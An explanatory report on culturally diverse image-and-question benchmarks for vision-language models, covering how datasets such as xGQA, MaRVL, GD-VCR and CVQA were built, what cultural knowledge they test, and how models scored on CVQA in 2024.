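# Culturally diverse image-and-question benchmarks for vision-language models

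## What a culturally diverse vision-language benchmark is

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and either answers in text or scores how well an image and a text match. ChatGPT and Gemini answer in text when a user uploads a photograph and asks about it. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, gives a numerical score for how well a picture and a caption match. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers that researchers use to compare models. A culturally diverse vision-language benchmark pairs images from many parts of the world with questions that people who live there can answer, such as what a dish is called or what a headdress means.

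Most of these benchmarks use visual question answering (VQA), a task in which a model answers a natural-language question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version of this task in *VQA*. They took 204,721 photographs from MS COCO, a Microsoft collection of scenes with several everyday objects, and asked crowd workers to write three questions about each. Workers had to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that any human could easily answer while looking at the scene. Ten other people then answered each question.

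An open-ended question comes without options, so the model must produce the answer and the researchers must decide which wordings count as right. In the 2015 dataset, an answer earned min(*n*/3, 1) points, where *n* is the number of people who had given exactly that answer, so three matches earned full credit. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer alongside distractors, which are wrong but plausible options. Accuracy is then the share of questions on which the model picks the right answer.

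Accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance level. Random guessing scores 25% with four options and 50% on true/false statements. A model that scores 40% on a four-option test is a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score; on a true/false test, the equivalent score is 60%. Wrong options that are easy to rule out can also raise a score. Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, preferred open-ended questions for that reason, although they note that exact word matching underestimates what a model knows.

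Most tests of current models are zero-shot, meaning the model gets the image and the question without any training on examples from the dataset. Older work on several languages used the term more loosely, calling a test zero-shot if the model had trained on none of the questions in the test language, even if it had trained on thousands of English questions of the same kind.

### Western pictures, translated questions

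Whether "any human" can answer a question depends on the picture, and the pictures in the early collections came from a small part of the world. *No Classification without Representation* (2017) lists the United States and Great Britain among the top sources of two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) maps those two collections and COCO using location data from the photo site Flickr. All three had far too few scenes from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to population.

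DeVries and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems from 2019 on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Accuracy was about 15 points higher on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. It was also about 10% lower in homes with incomes below $50 a month than in homes with incomes above $3,500, so income may explain some of the difference between countries. The team traced part of the problem to collecting images by searching for English words. When they searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi, they got visibly different pictures.

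English also shaped the list of things to photograph. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, an English lexical database. *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) found that 147 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet's most used subset are kinds of dog. Most of the 1,000 categories have a Wikipedia page in 30 languages or fewer. COCO and Visual Genome, another source of photographs for VQA, build on the same hierarchy of categories.

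Researchers added more languages to these benchmarks before they added more varied pictures. For *xGQA*, Pfeiffer, Geigle and colleagues (2021) started from GQA, an English dataset whose questions a program had generated from templates ("Who is wearing jeans?"). University students translated 12,578 of the questions, covering 398 images, into German, Portuguese, Russian, Indonesian, Bengali, Korean and Chinese. The expected answers stayed in English. Models trained on the English questions scored around 38 points lower on average in the other languages. Because the pictures and the content of the questions stay the same, this drop is a fairly clean measure of the effect of changing the language.

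The Bengali version of xGQA asks about the same 398 images as the English one. *Centurio* (2025), a later study of multilingual models that uses xGQA's 300-image test portion, lists Visual Genome as the source of the images, and *MaXM* (2022) notes that xGQA shares COCO images with a standard English training set. Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) created *CVQA* to address the problem of benchmarks that add languages but keep the same Western-centric images.

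Newer images alone do not make a benchmark culturally diverse either. The MaXM dataset has questions and answers in seven languages, and its images come from a collection with captions from 36 regions. Awal and colleagues sorted 100 of its English questions by hand. About two-fifths were about the general scene, a fifth were about counting, another fifth were yes-or-no questions, and the rest were about colour and position. People who live in the place shown have little advantage in answering any of these.

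A dataset can be diverse in its languages, in its images, or in the people who decide what to ask, and it can have any one of these without the others. xGQA is diverse only in its languages. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) describes ArtELingo-28 as a collection of responses to cultural artefacts from speakers of languages mostly of Africa and South-East Asia. Its diversity lies in the range of people rather than in local imagery. The choice of question is the easiest of the three to overlook. In *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) call this "aboutness", meaning what people in a culture care to talk about. Their example is beer reviews, which are often used to test language software but mean little where nobody drinks beer.

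Hershcovich and colleagues also warn against treating language and culture as the same thing. English speakers do not all share a single set of norms and interests, while the Nordic countries have a fairly homogeneous culture but speak several languages. Adding languages to a benchmark therefore does not automatically add cultures, and a benchmark entirely in English can still cover many cultures.

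### Two forerunners from 2021

Native speakers chose both the concepts and the images in MaRVL, a dataset that Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues built in response to ImageNet. It covers Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. For each language, five speakers named common things from their own culture in 18 broad fields, such as musical instruments, and the team kept the most popular ones that at least two speakers had named. That left 86 to 96 concepts per language. About a fifth of the concepts, from 8% for Swahili to 30% for Tamil, have no entry in the English WordNet, which suggests how much an English word list leaves out.

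Other native speakers then gathered images of each concept from the web. A writer saw eight of these images in four pairs and wrote a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. The model must classify the sentence as true or false for each pair. The final dataset has 4,914 images and 5,670 true/false items, and new annotators agreed with the labels 96% of the time. Models from 2021 did far worse on it than on an English dataset with the same task. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a combination of unfamiliar concepts, unfamiliar images and the change of language, so it does not measure cultural knowledge alone.

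MaRVL's task also doesn't always require cultural knowledge. One Tamil item shows jallikattu, a bull-taming event, with the statement that more than two players in yellow shirts appear in one of the photographs. A viewer who has never heard of jallikattu can count the shirts. Awal and colleagues make this criticism of MaRVL in general, arguing that it tests reasoning such as counting and spatial relations on culturally varied pictures, but not what members of a culture know about those pictures.

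GD-VCR, published the same month in *Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to testing such knowledge. It has 886 four-option English questions about 328 scenes, mainly from films and television series. The scenes come from the West (100), East Asia (101), South Asia (87) and Africa (40). Annotators looked for events that occur everywhere but look different from place to place, such as weddings, funerals and festivals, and people familiar with each region wrote questions like "Why is this person so happy?" The wrong options are correct answers to questions in an older dataset of mostly Western film scenes.

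Yin and colleagues trained two models from that period on the older dataset and tested them on the new one. VisualBERT, the weaker of the two, scored 64% on Western scenes, 55% on South Asian, 48% on African and 46% on East Asian ones. A text-only baseline, given the question but not the image, scored between 33% and 37% in all four regions, so the wording of the questions helped about equally little in each. The regional gap was small when the model only had to recognise clothes or objects and larger when it had to infer what was happening.

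People in the United Kingdom and the United States answered a sample of 160 GD-VCR questions. They scored between 83% and 93% for every region, although most of the scenes were foreign to them. The question writers were told to avoid local names and use common English expressions, and a viewer with a general idea of weddings can evidently work out most of the answers. GD-VCR therefore showed that models failed at inferences outsiders could make, but it is a weaker test of knowledge that only residents have. Later datasets aim to test that knowledge directly. Awal and colleagues, for example, asked their annotators for questions that are easy for someone from their own culture and hard for everyone else.

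### Country as a stand-in for culture

None of this work starts from a worked-out theory of culture, and neither does most research on language models. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read 90 papers on text-only models and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers instead used proxies, measurable things that stand in for culture. Demographic proxies are characteristics of people, such as region, language, religion or age. Semantic proxies are subjects, such as food or etiquette. A question about a festival in Peru combines a demographic proxy (Peru) with a semantic one (the festival). Of the 90 papers, 37 used region as a proxy and 35 used language.

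In image benchmarks, "culture" usually means what Hershcovich and colleagues call common ground, the knowledge that people in a community can assume others have. Romero and colleagues describe it as information about local dishes, history and places that people in a region generally share. This is a narrow part of culture. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) argues that all existing cultural benchmarks for vision-language models test the recognition of objects, places, practices and artefacts, and that none tests how culture shapes what people think or how they deal with each other. That is true of most of the questions, but GD-VCR includes questions about motives and relationships.

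Researchers usually use country as a proxy for culture, treating a country's residents as one group because smaller groups are hard to sample. In *NormViz*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) give the standard defence that, although culture crosses borders, people in a country share history and lived experience, and the country is a practical starting point for tagging data by place. It is also much easier to recruit annotators from Kenya than from one community within it. Yin and colleagues used four regions "due to resource constraints" and acknowledged that people in one region may differ in beliefs and behaviour.

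CVQA uses a slightly finer unit, dividing its questions by country-language pair, so that Indonesia-Javanese and Indonesia-Indonesian are separate sets, as are Mexico-Spanish and Spain-Spanish. Researchers still have to decide which pairs count as one culture. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats most pairs as separate cultures, but groups all the Indian pairs into one culture, all the Indonesian pairs into another, and all the Spanish-language pairs, from several countries, into a third.

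The choice of groups matters because the main result of most of these benchmarks is a regional gap, the difference in a model's score between questions from different countries or regions. Grouping the questions differently may change the gap even if the model stays the same.

The table below compares xGQA and the two forerunners with four later datasets: CVQA, CulturalVQA (by Awal and colleagues), CultureVerse, and NormViz-Bench, which covers social norms. Liu, Jin and colleagues assembled CultureVerse largely by machine for *CultureVLM* (2025). The CVQA totals come from Romero and colleagues; comparison tables in other papers still list 28 countries and 9,044 questions.

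| Dataset | Year | Countries | Images | Questions | Form of answer | Who wrote the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xGQA, Pfeiffer and colleagues | 2021 | None specified; 8 languages | 398 | 12,578 per language | Short answer in English | A program; students translated |
| MaRVL, Liu and colleagues | 2021 | None specified; 5 languages | 4,914 | 5,670 | True/false | Native-speaking translators |
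| GD-VCR, Yin and colleagues | 2021 | 4 regions | 328 | 886 | Four options | People familiar with the region |
| CVQA, Romero and colleagues | 2024 | 30 | 5,239 | 10,374 | Four options | Fluent speakers who know the place |
| CulturalVQA, Awal and colleagues | 2024 | 11 | 2,328 | 2,378 | Open-ended | Annotators from the culture |
| CultureVerse (test set), Liu and colleagues | 2025 | 188, with regions | 11,085 | 31,382 | Multiple choice | GPT-4o; people checked |
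| NormViz-Bench, Yerukola and colleagues | 2026 | 16 | 6,544, in 3,272 pairs | One standard question per image | Three options | The researchers; local annotators set the labels |

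## What a photograph shows that a question in words leaves out

Researchers can test cultural knowledge without images, and several had done so before CVQA. The main reason to add a photograph is that a question in words alone has to name its subject, and the name of a local thing usually reveals where it comes from.

In their guidelines for CVQA's question writers, Romero and colleagues accept the question "In which month is this celebration held?" because a reader has to look at the photograph to find out which celebration it is. They reject the same question about "the celebration of the 'Mama Negra'". Mama Negra is a festival in Ecuador, and a model that has read about it can give the month without looking at the photograph.

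The answer is the same whether the question names the festival or shows a photograph of it. When the festival is named, the model only has to recall the month, but with a photograph it must first identify the festival from what people are wearing and doing. A wrong answer to the photograph version could come from either step, so it is useful to ask both versions. A model that gives the right month for the name but not for the photograph has failed to recognise the festival.

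The rule that a question must require the image is harder to follow than it looks. The guidelines give "What is the name of this monument located in Quito?" as an acceptable example, and the correct option is the Virgin of El Panecillo. El Panecillo is a hill in Quito, so someone who knows the city can choose that option without seeing the photograph. Romero and colleagues list questions answerable without the image among the common mistakes they asked validators to look for. Text-only baselines, discussed later, measure how much such clues help.

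A question is also not cultural just because answering it requires the picture, as the yellow shirts in MaRVL showed. Romero and colleagues give a similar sample question about the colour of the T-shirt worn by the youngest member of a group.

### Recognition, detail and meaning

When a question doesn't name the object it asks about, a model may have to recognise something local, notice the details that distinguish it from similar things, and know what it stands for. Awal and colleagues published five mistakes by GPT-4o, the strongest model in their 2024 test, and three of them show fairly clearly how these demands differ.

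One question asks what the traditional occupation of the man in a photograph is called. The annotators' answer was Naghali, a traditional Iranian storyteller, but GPT-4o answered "Dervish", a member of a Sufi religious order. The question contains no clue to the country or the job, so the model had to rely on the picture alone. Its answer fits the region, which suggests that it recognised the general style of dress but not the occupation.

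The question about the Turkish tea glass depends on a detail, the shape of the glass. When asked what type of glass Turkish people use for the drink in the picture, GPT-4o said a tulip glass, but the annotators had written "slim-waisted glass". Awal and colleagues treat this as confusion with a kind of beer glass, though the difference may be partly in wording, since English speakers often call the Turkish glass tulip-shaped. The question also mentions Turkish people, so a model could guess that the drink is tea without seeing the picture.

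In the third case GPT-4o recognised the object but didn't answer the question. When asked what the item is a sign of in Nigerian culture, it answered "Coral Beads", while the annotators' answer was royalty. Awal and colleagues also say that the beads symbolise wealth and heritage, so even the intended meaning is not entirely settled. GPT-4o made a similar mistake about a cow, answering that Indians compare it to Jupiter when the expected answer was Earth.

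A picture adds the least in these last two cases. Once a model has identified the coral beads or the cow, it needs the same knowledge that a text question would test, such as what coral beads symbolise in Nigeria. The picture matters more for the storyteller, because any text question that used his title would remove the difficulty of recognising him. Awal and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate failures, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often each kind occurs.

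### One word for things that look different

Ordinary words can also leave out differences that a photograph shows. A text question about soap would use the same word for the soap in a Nepali household and in a British one. An image recognition system might not treat the two alike, because they can look different, as the photographs used by DeVries and colleagues in 2019 show.

The photographs come from Dollar Street, a collection that a team of photographers made to show everyday life at different income levels. DeVries and colleagues used 117 of its 135 classes, leaving out abstract ones such as "most loved item". Each of the six systems ranked labels for each photograph, and human annotators counted the result as correct if any of the top five labels matched the true class. Accuracy was lower for photographs from poorer countries and homes. On the paper's map of average accuracy by country,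 the colour scale runs from about 60% to 90%.

All six systems labelled the soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month as food, with guesses including cheese, bread and confectionery. For soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, they gave labels like "sink", "faucet" and "soap dispenser". DeVries and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to objects of the same class looking different from place to place and appearing in different surroundings, such as toothbrushes in homes that have no bathroom.

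Some labels in Dollar Street describe what an object is for. In poorer homes, "refrigerators" may be pots and pans that a family uses to keep things cool. A system that labels such a photograph "pot" is correct but gets no credit. All the annotators lived in the United States, although DeVries and colleagues judged from a qualitative check that this had very little effect.

These scores come from 2019 recognition software and don't show how well current vision-language models perform, but the objects themselves still differ. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compares photographs by factors such as colour, shape, texture, pose and background, and lists the classes that vary most. Radios in low-income and high-income homes differ mainly in colour, shape and subcategory. Toilet paper differs in colour, pose and background, and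 chickens in Asia and Europe differ in colour, shape and how much of the bird is in view.

A photograph of a radio tests whether a model can recognise one, which the word "radio" does not. But mistakes can have causes other than a lack of cultural knowledge. A half-hidden chicken, for example, is harder to recognise in any country. Differences in income, camera angle and background can produce a regional gap in accuracy even when a model knows the local customs well.

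### What people mention in the same picture

We can also compare what speakers of different languages say about the same picture. This matters for benchmarks because whoever writes a question has to decide what in the picture is worth asking about.

The usual source for such comparisons is Crossmodal-3600, or XM3600, a set of 3,600 photographs from many countries with original captions in 36 languages. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, analysed 31 of the languages. They translated the captions into English by machine, matched the nouns to entries in WordNet, and checked by hand which of 25 broad categories were visible in each photograph. They then calculated how often people mentioned a thing when it was there to be mentioned:

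saliency = (captions in one language that mention the thing) / (all captions of that image in that language)

One photograph shows two Balinese dancers. Both Indonesian captions mention a dancer, so the saliency of "dancer" in Indonesian is 2/2. In Dutch it is 1/3, because only one of the three captions mentions a dancer. Of the other two, one mentions just two people in costume and the other a traditional Asian costume.

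People mostly agree on what matters in a picture. Averaged over the images in which they appear, animals have a saliency of 0.69, food 0.67 and people 0.66, while jewellery has 0.07. Languages differ most on things that are usually in the background, first sky, then plants and mountains. Speakers of geographically close languages tend to mention the same things, but the correlation is weak (0.34).

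Only two annotators per language wrote captions for XM3600, so a difference between two languages could just reflect the four people who wrote them. To compare English and Japanese more closely, Berger and Ponti used COCO, which has about 120,000 images with roughly five captions each in both languages. About 2,100 people wrote the Japanese captions. Clothing came up 2.1 times as often in the Japanese captions, and writing implements came up 2.1 times as often in the English ones.

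The instructions may explain some of this. COCO's English writers were told not to describe unimportant details, so they might have left out a shirt, while the Japanese writers had no such rule. But the clothing ratio was even higher, 3.8, in XM3600, where all the writers had the same instructions. The result is fairly believable because the two datasets agree, even though COCO's instructions were unequal and XM3600 had too few writers. Within clothing, though, only shirts differed significantly in both datasets.

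What people mention in a photograph depends on the scene as well as the viewer. Speakers of all 31 languages mentioned more objects in photographs from Japanese-speaking places than in those from English-speaking places. Psychologists had earlier found that Japanese participants talk more about the background of a scene than Americans do. Berger and Ponti's result supports the idea that crowded surroundings partly explain this habit.

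Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, measured how much of a picture goes unmentioned when all its captions are in one language. Using captions in seven languages from XM3600, they compared sets in a single language with sets of the same size from three languages. After translation into English, the single-language sets mentioned 2.98 different objects on average and the mixed sets 4.35, or 46% more. Any two languages shared 63% of the objects but only 40% of the relations between objects.

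Each language had only two annotators, so some of that increase must come from having more people in the mixed sets. A further check by Ye and colleagues suggests that language still plays a part. They trained a model on captions translated from Japanese, then scored its captions on a scale that rewards mentioning the same objects and relations as the reference captions. It scored 0.27 against references translated from Japanese and 0.23 against English ones.

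*Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception* (2024) points out that multilingual models often rely on translated captions. A translated caption keeps the original writer's choice of what to mention, so a Japanese translation of an English caption will not include a detail, such as a shirt, that the English writer left out but a Japanese writer might have mentioned. Translated questions, like those in xGQA, have the same limitation.

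### What cultural theory would ask of a picture

Local people can still write shallow questions. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) looked at 35 recent papers and concluded that the image categories and methods in many of them don't draw on the fields that study how pictures carry meaning. They complain that benchmarks often reduce culture to naming things in categories like food and clothing. CVQA, for instance, took most of its categories from a general question-answering dataset. They propose five frameworks to address these problems.

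They use the term "processual grounding" for the question of who decides what an image means. They want members of the culture to decide, and recommend methods such as Photovoice, in which a community takes and discusses its own photographs. CVQA already does this in part, since Romero and colleagues encouraged annotators to use personal photographs and had them write their own questions.

The framework of material and embodied culture is about how people make and use things. Yadav and colleagues apply it to a CVQA photograph of puto bumbong, a Filipino rice cake. CVQA's questions cover the cake's name, the brown substance on it, and when people usually sell it. Yadav and colleagues would add who typically makes or eats it, and whether it comes from homes, street stalls or factories. These are good questions that someone unfamiliar with the cake would struggle to answer. Yadav and colleagues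 would also add a question about the colour of the main food item, which anyone could answer from the photograph alone.

Symbolic and semiotic encoding covers the difference between what a picture shows and what it suggests. For a photograph of a white dove at a peace rally, Yadav and colleagues would have a model choose which of two captions conveys the cultural meaning. One mentions a white bird in flight, and the other a dove "symbolising peace". A model could choose correctly from the word "symbolising" alone, without using the photograph, which is the same flaw as in the question that named the Mama Negra. Both captions would need to offer a symbolic reading, so that the model had to use the photograph to choose between them.

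Under contextual interpretation, the same picture can mean different things to different viewers. A circle made with thumb and forefinger means "OK" in the United States and is offensive in Turkey or Brazil. Yadav and colleagues develop contextual interpretation mainly for systems that generate images, where insiders would choose what to depict and then judge the result. The approach is awkward for multiple-choice tests because a question about the gesture has no right answer unless it specifies whose interpretation counts.

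The last framework, temporality, is about how cultures change over time. Newspaper advertisements from the 1950s represent race and gender very differently from today's. Yadav and colleagues suggest testing models on archives that span decades, to see whether they detect such shifts or treat a culture as unchanging.

Yadav and colleagues claim that current models rarely grasp symbolic meaning, but they wrote a position paper and ran no experiments, so the claim needs evidence from elsewhere. In *VULCA-BENCH*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used works of art to try to measure how well models grasp such meaning. The dataset covers eight traditions and pairs 7,410 images with critiques by specialists, in Chinese and English.

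Each critique has five layers: visual perception, technical analysis, cultural symbolism, historical context and philosophical aesthetics. Yu and colleagues adapted them from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who in 1939 distinguished between describing forms, recognising conventional symbols and interpreting the world view behind them. A model shown a Chinese ink painting of plum blossom might name the flowers and the ink-wash technique, which covers the first two layers. The third layer requires knowing that plum blossom stands for resilience. The fourth requires placing the painting within the Four Gentlemen, a tradition of plant subjects, and the fifth requires discussing ideas such as *qiyun shengdong*, or "spirit resonance".

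Yu and colleagues divided the layers into 25 to 30 specific points for each tradition. In a pilot, five models wrote critiques of 336 works from seven traditions, and a program searched the critiques for keywords linked to each point. The score is the share of a tradition's points that the program found. The models covered 78% to 89% of the points in the first two layers and 41% to 58% in the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in both groups of layers, and GPT-4o had the largest drop, from 87% to 47%.

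The specialists' own critiques also cover fewer of the points in the upper layers, 70% to 89%, compared with at least 93% in the lower two. So the drop of 31 to 40 points can't be attributed entirely to the models. Keyword matching is also a crude measure of understanding. When experts checked the program's hits, they judged 78% to be right. Yu and colleagues also found models using terms such as *qiyun shengdong* without explaining where the painting shows it, and a keyword search can count those uses as hits.

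The pilot covers a narrower range of cultures than one would expect from eight traditions. Western and Chinese art make up 82% of the pairs. "Mural" (Buddhist wall painting) and "Hermitage" (Russian and European court art) count as separate traditions, but the Chinese and Western teams wrote their critiques. Museum paintings also come with centuries of published commentary, unlike a photograph of a meal. The pilot is reasonable evidence that models from 2024 and 2025 wrote more fully about what was in an artwork than about its meaning, but it is much weaker evidence about everyday pictures.

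### Could a caption replace the picture?

One objection is that anything visible in a photograph can be put into words. Someone could describe the Iranian storyteller's clothes, posture and surroundings without using his title, and a text-only model could try to name his occupation from the description. If it succeeded, the photograph would have added only a test of visual perception.

A description's content depends on who writes it. A resident is likely to use the local name and give the answer away. An outsider may omit the detail that matters, as the Dutch writer did when mentioning two people in costume. The writer also cannot know which detail to include before seeing the question. But a caption written for the tea-glass question would mention the narrow waist, so the model would not have to find that detail in the image.

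Awal and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind by giving GPT-4 their questions together with the names of things that Google Lens, an image search tool, had found in each picture. GPT-4 scored higher than it did with the question alone, but still far below the model that had the image. The exception was Brazil, where the object names worked very well, probably because many of the questions need only a coarse look at the picture. A list of names is a poor caption, however, because it leaves out shape, position and what people are doing.

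A fair experiment would ask the same model the same questions under four conditions. The model would get the photograph in the first, descriptions written by residents in the second, descriptions written by outsiders in the third, and only the object's name in the fourth. Neither group of writers would see the questions or use local names.

If the outsiders' descriptions worked as well as the photographs, the objection would be right, at least for those questions. If only the residents' descriptions worked as well, the photograph would test whether a model picks up the details that local people notice. If neither set of descriptions worked but the name alone did, the model would have the facts but be unable to connect them to what the thing looks like. If the name did not help either, the model would lack knowledge that a text question could have tested more easily.

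People from the culture would also have to take the test in every condition, because a model may handle text better than images and could score higher with a description than with the photograph, even though the description contains less. If these people did well with the photographs and poorly with the descriptions, the descriptions would have left out something that the photographs contained. Researchers have tried replacing images with descriptions in tests of social norms, which are discussed later in this report.

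## CVQA: photographs and questions from 30 countries

CVQA is the best-known attempt to gather questions that need both a local photograph and local knowledge. Researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi led the project, and more than 70 people from many institutions took part. They collected the data in 2023 and 2024. Alham Fikri Aji, one of the project's leaders, says in MBZUAI's article *Cultural awareness in AI* (2025) that they didn't translate an existing English dataset because translation loses context and can produce questions that people in the region wouldn't necessarily ask.

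### Recruiting the annotators

Romero and colleagues found their annotators through linguistic groups and networks of language-technology researchers. They took their approach from Masakhane, NusaCrowd and AI4Bharat, community projects that build language resources for Africa, Indonesia and India. Aji already worked with researchers in South-East Asia, and his colleague Thamar Solorio with communities in the Americas. Annotators had to speak the language fluently and know the local culture.

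Contributors could become authors of the paper if they supplied at least 100 validated questions or managed several country-language pairs. The guidelines allowed at most three annotators per pair, one of whom led the team and recruited the others. 76 people worked on 39 pairs, or about two per pair, so the questions for Mongolia, for example, reflect what a few Mongolian speakers thought worth asking.

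Our information about these people comes from an anonymous questionnaire that only 36 of the 76 had completed. Of those who responded, about 89% had lived in the country for more than 16 years, many were between 18 and 30, and about a third were women. Romero and colleagues call this a rough picture of the group. Recruiting through research networks probably also favoured people with a university education. Age and education could matter most in a category like pop culture, where a student and a pensioner from the same city may know different names.

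### Writing and checking a question

Each annotator started with a photograph. The guidelines strongly recommended personal ones, including pictures from family and friends, because images from the web may already be in a model's training data. Few people have their own picture of a film star or a distant monument, so annotators could also use openly licensed images from sites such as Flickr and Wikimedia Commons. The share of personal photographs is highest for food and lowest for pop culture.

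Annotators had to blur the faces of private individuals and any text that would reveal the answer, such as a sign naming a monument. Public figures and fictional characters could remain recognisable. The organisers then removed location data and other metadata, and discarded images whose licences didn't allow this use.

For each image, the annotator wrote up to three questions in the local language and translated them into English by hand. Every question had one correct answer and three distractors, and had to make sense without the options. The guidelines rule out "What song is not performed by this musician" because nobody could answer it without a list to choose from. They also rule out "Where is this monument located?" because a city, a province and a country would all be correct answers, a problem that asking for the city avoids.

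The guidelines include a sample item for the Ireland-Irish pair, with a photograph of a group of statues in Dublin and three questions. The first, in Irish, is "Cén cathair ina bhfuil na dealbha seo?" The table gives the content of all three questions in English.

| What the question asks | Correct answer | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Which city the statues are in | Dublin | Paris, Cork, Berlin |
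| Which event in history they represent | The Great Famine | The rising of 1916, the Flight of the Earls, a war in 1835 |
| Which river runs next to them | The Liffey | The Shannon, the King's River, the Thames |

The question about the historical event is the hardest to answer by elimination, because knowing the country doesn't rule out any of the options. The question about the city is easier. A model that knows the photograph is from Ireland, or guesses so because the question is in Irish, can rule out Paris and Berlin and has a 50% chance of guessing right. Anyone who knows that the statues are in Dublin can work out that the river is the Liffey. Questions about the same photograph are not independent tests, since recognising the statues could be enough to answer all three.

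Some of the samples are weaker. One shows a flag-raising squad in Indonesia and asks which year the photograph is from, offering 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2023. Unless something in the picture shows the date, even an Indonesian could only guess, and knowing the year would not demonstrate much cultural knowledge. The guidelines nevertheless list the question as acceptable.

The translation can also make a question easier. In the sample about the Filipino rice cake, one distractor is "latik", which becomes "toasted coconut" in English. In a Javanese sample, "mlijo" becomes "grocery man". A model that doesn't know these words can compare the English descriptions with the picture. Other options, including the names of the rice cakes, are the same in both versions. Part of the difference between a model's English and local-language scores may therefore come from extra information in the translation.

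A second annotator from the same country-language pair checked every question and could correct, comment on or approve the entry. The organisers also made spot checks throughout. Common mistakes included typing errors, questions with no cultural content and images from unsuitable sources.

The validators reviewed complete entries, so we can't tell from their approval whether they would have given the same answers unprompted. Romero and colleagues don't report a human agreement score, which measures how often one local annotator's answer matches those of others from the same country. Without one, we don't know how many of CVQA's questions have disputed or mistaken answers.

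### The finished dataset

CVQA has 5,239 images and 10,374 questions. It covers 31 languages in 13 scripts, divided into 39 country-language pairs. Each pair has at least 200 questions, and the average is 266. According to *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Egypt has 203 questions and Bulgaria has 371.

Asia accounts for 19 of the pairs, Europe and Latin America for seven each, and Africa for six. India has six pairs and Indonesia four, and Spanish is paired with seven countries. The names of the pairs can mislead when a country has only one. France's only pair is France-Breton, so a score for "France" covers only questions by Breton speakers and is little evidence of a model's knowledge of the rest of the country.

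The ten categories are:

- vehicles and transportation
- cooking and food
- people and everyday life
- sports and recreation
- plants and animals
- objects, materials and clothing
- brands and products
- geography, buildings and landmarks
- tradition, art and history
- public figures and pop culture

Seven of the categories come from OK-VQA, a 2019 English dataset whose questions require outside knowledge. Romero and colleagues split OK-VQA's single category for geography, history, language and culture into two and added pop culture. They set no quotas, so the mix of subjects varies between country-language pairs. Most questions ask "what", but the India-Bengali set has an unusually large number of "how" questions.

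The first version of CVQA had 9,044 questions from 28 countries, and many papers cite these figures. Its datasheet lists 26 languages and 33 country-language pairs. Romero and colleagues later added 1,330 questions for Kenya-Swahili, Rwanda-Kinyarwanda and four more Indian languages (Hindi, Marathi, Telugu and Urdu).

Romero and colleagues' abstract in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings still gives the earlier totals, so people who cite that version are likely to repeat them. Two papers that report an average CVQA score may therefore have used different sets of countries.

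### Turning a model's output into an answer

Romero and colleagues tested eight models zero-shot. The standard prompt gave the country, the question and the four options, and the team ran it once in English and once in the local language.

LLaVA, mBLIP and InstructBLIP are open models that generate text. At each step, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The team looked only at the probabilities of the four option letters and took the highest:

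predicted option = the letter *x* among A, B, C and D with the highest P(*x* | image, prompt)

This method always produces an answer, even if the model would have written something irrelevant when left to reply freely.

CLIP and M-CLIP, a multilingual version of it, can't write an answer. They convert images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculate how similar the lists are. The team attached each option to the question, which gave four texts, and chose the one closest to the image:

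predicted option = the option *i* with the highest similarity(image, question + option *i*)

CLIP learned from about 400 million web images with English text. A question followed by an answer doesn't look much like a typical web caption, so the test may underestimate what CLIP can recognise. Romero and colleagues don't explain how they extracted answers from the two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash.

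### Results from 2024

The table gives the original results, which are now of historical interest. All of them come from prompts that named the country.

| Model (2024 test) | English prompt | Local-language prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 66.9% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.6% | 35.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0% | 31.9% |
| CLIP | 42.7% | 30.6% |
| mBLIP-BLOOMZ | 39.3% | 32.7% |
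| M-CLIP | 38.0% | 33.7% |
| mBLIP-mT0 | 31.3% | 30.9% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B was the best open model, but its English score was only a third of the way from chance to perfect. Romero and colleagues note that it scored much higher on established English tests, with 78.5% on VQAv2 and 62.0% on GQA. They conclude that culturally specific questions are harder. The comparison is loose because the tests have different formats and scoring rules. LLaVA also scored only 50.0% on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs, so a score near 50% isn't unique to cultural questions.

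When the question was in the local language, InstructBLIP lost 17 points, LLaVA lost 14 and GPT-4o lost only about one. Gemini-1.5-Flash rose from 66.9% to 68.5%, which contradicts Romero and colleagues' statement that performance drops "across all models". They may have meant only the open models, since they had just said they would use those for the remaining experiments. MBZUAI's article mentions the Gemini exception.

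The large drop in 2024 was therefore a problem with some of the open models. It happened partly because CLIP and InstructBLIP are English-only and the multilingual models didn't support every language in CVQA. When a model can't read the question, we can infer almost nothing about its cultural knowledge from a score near 30%.

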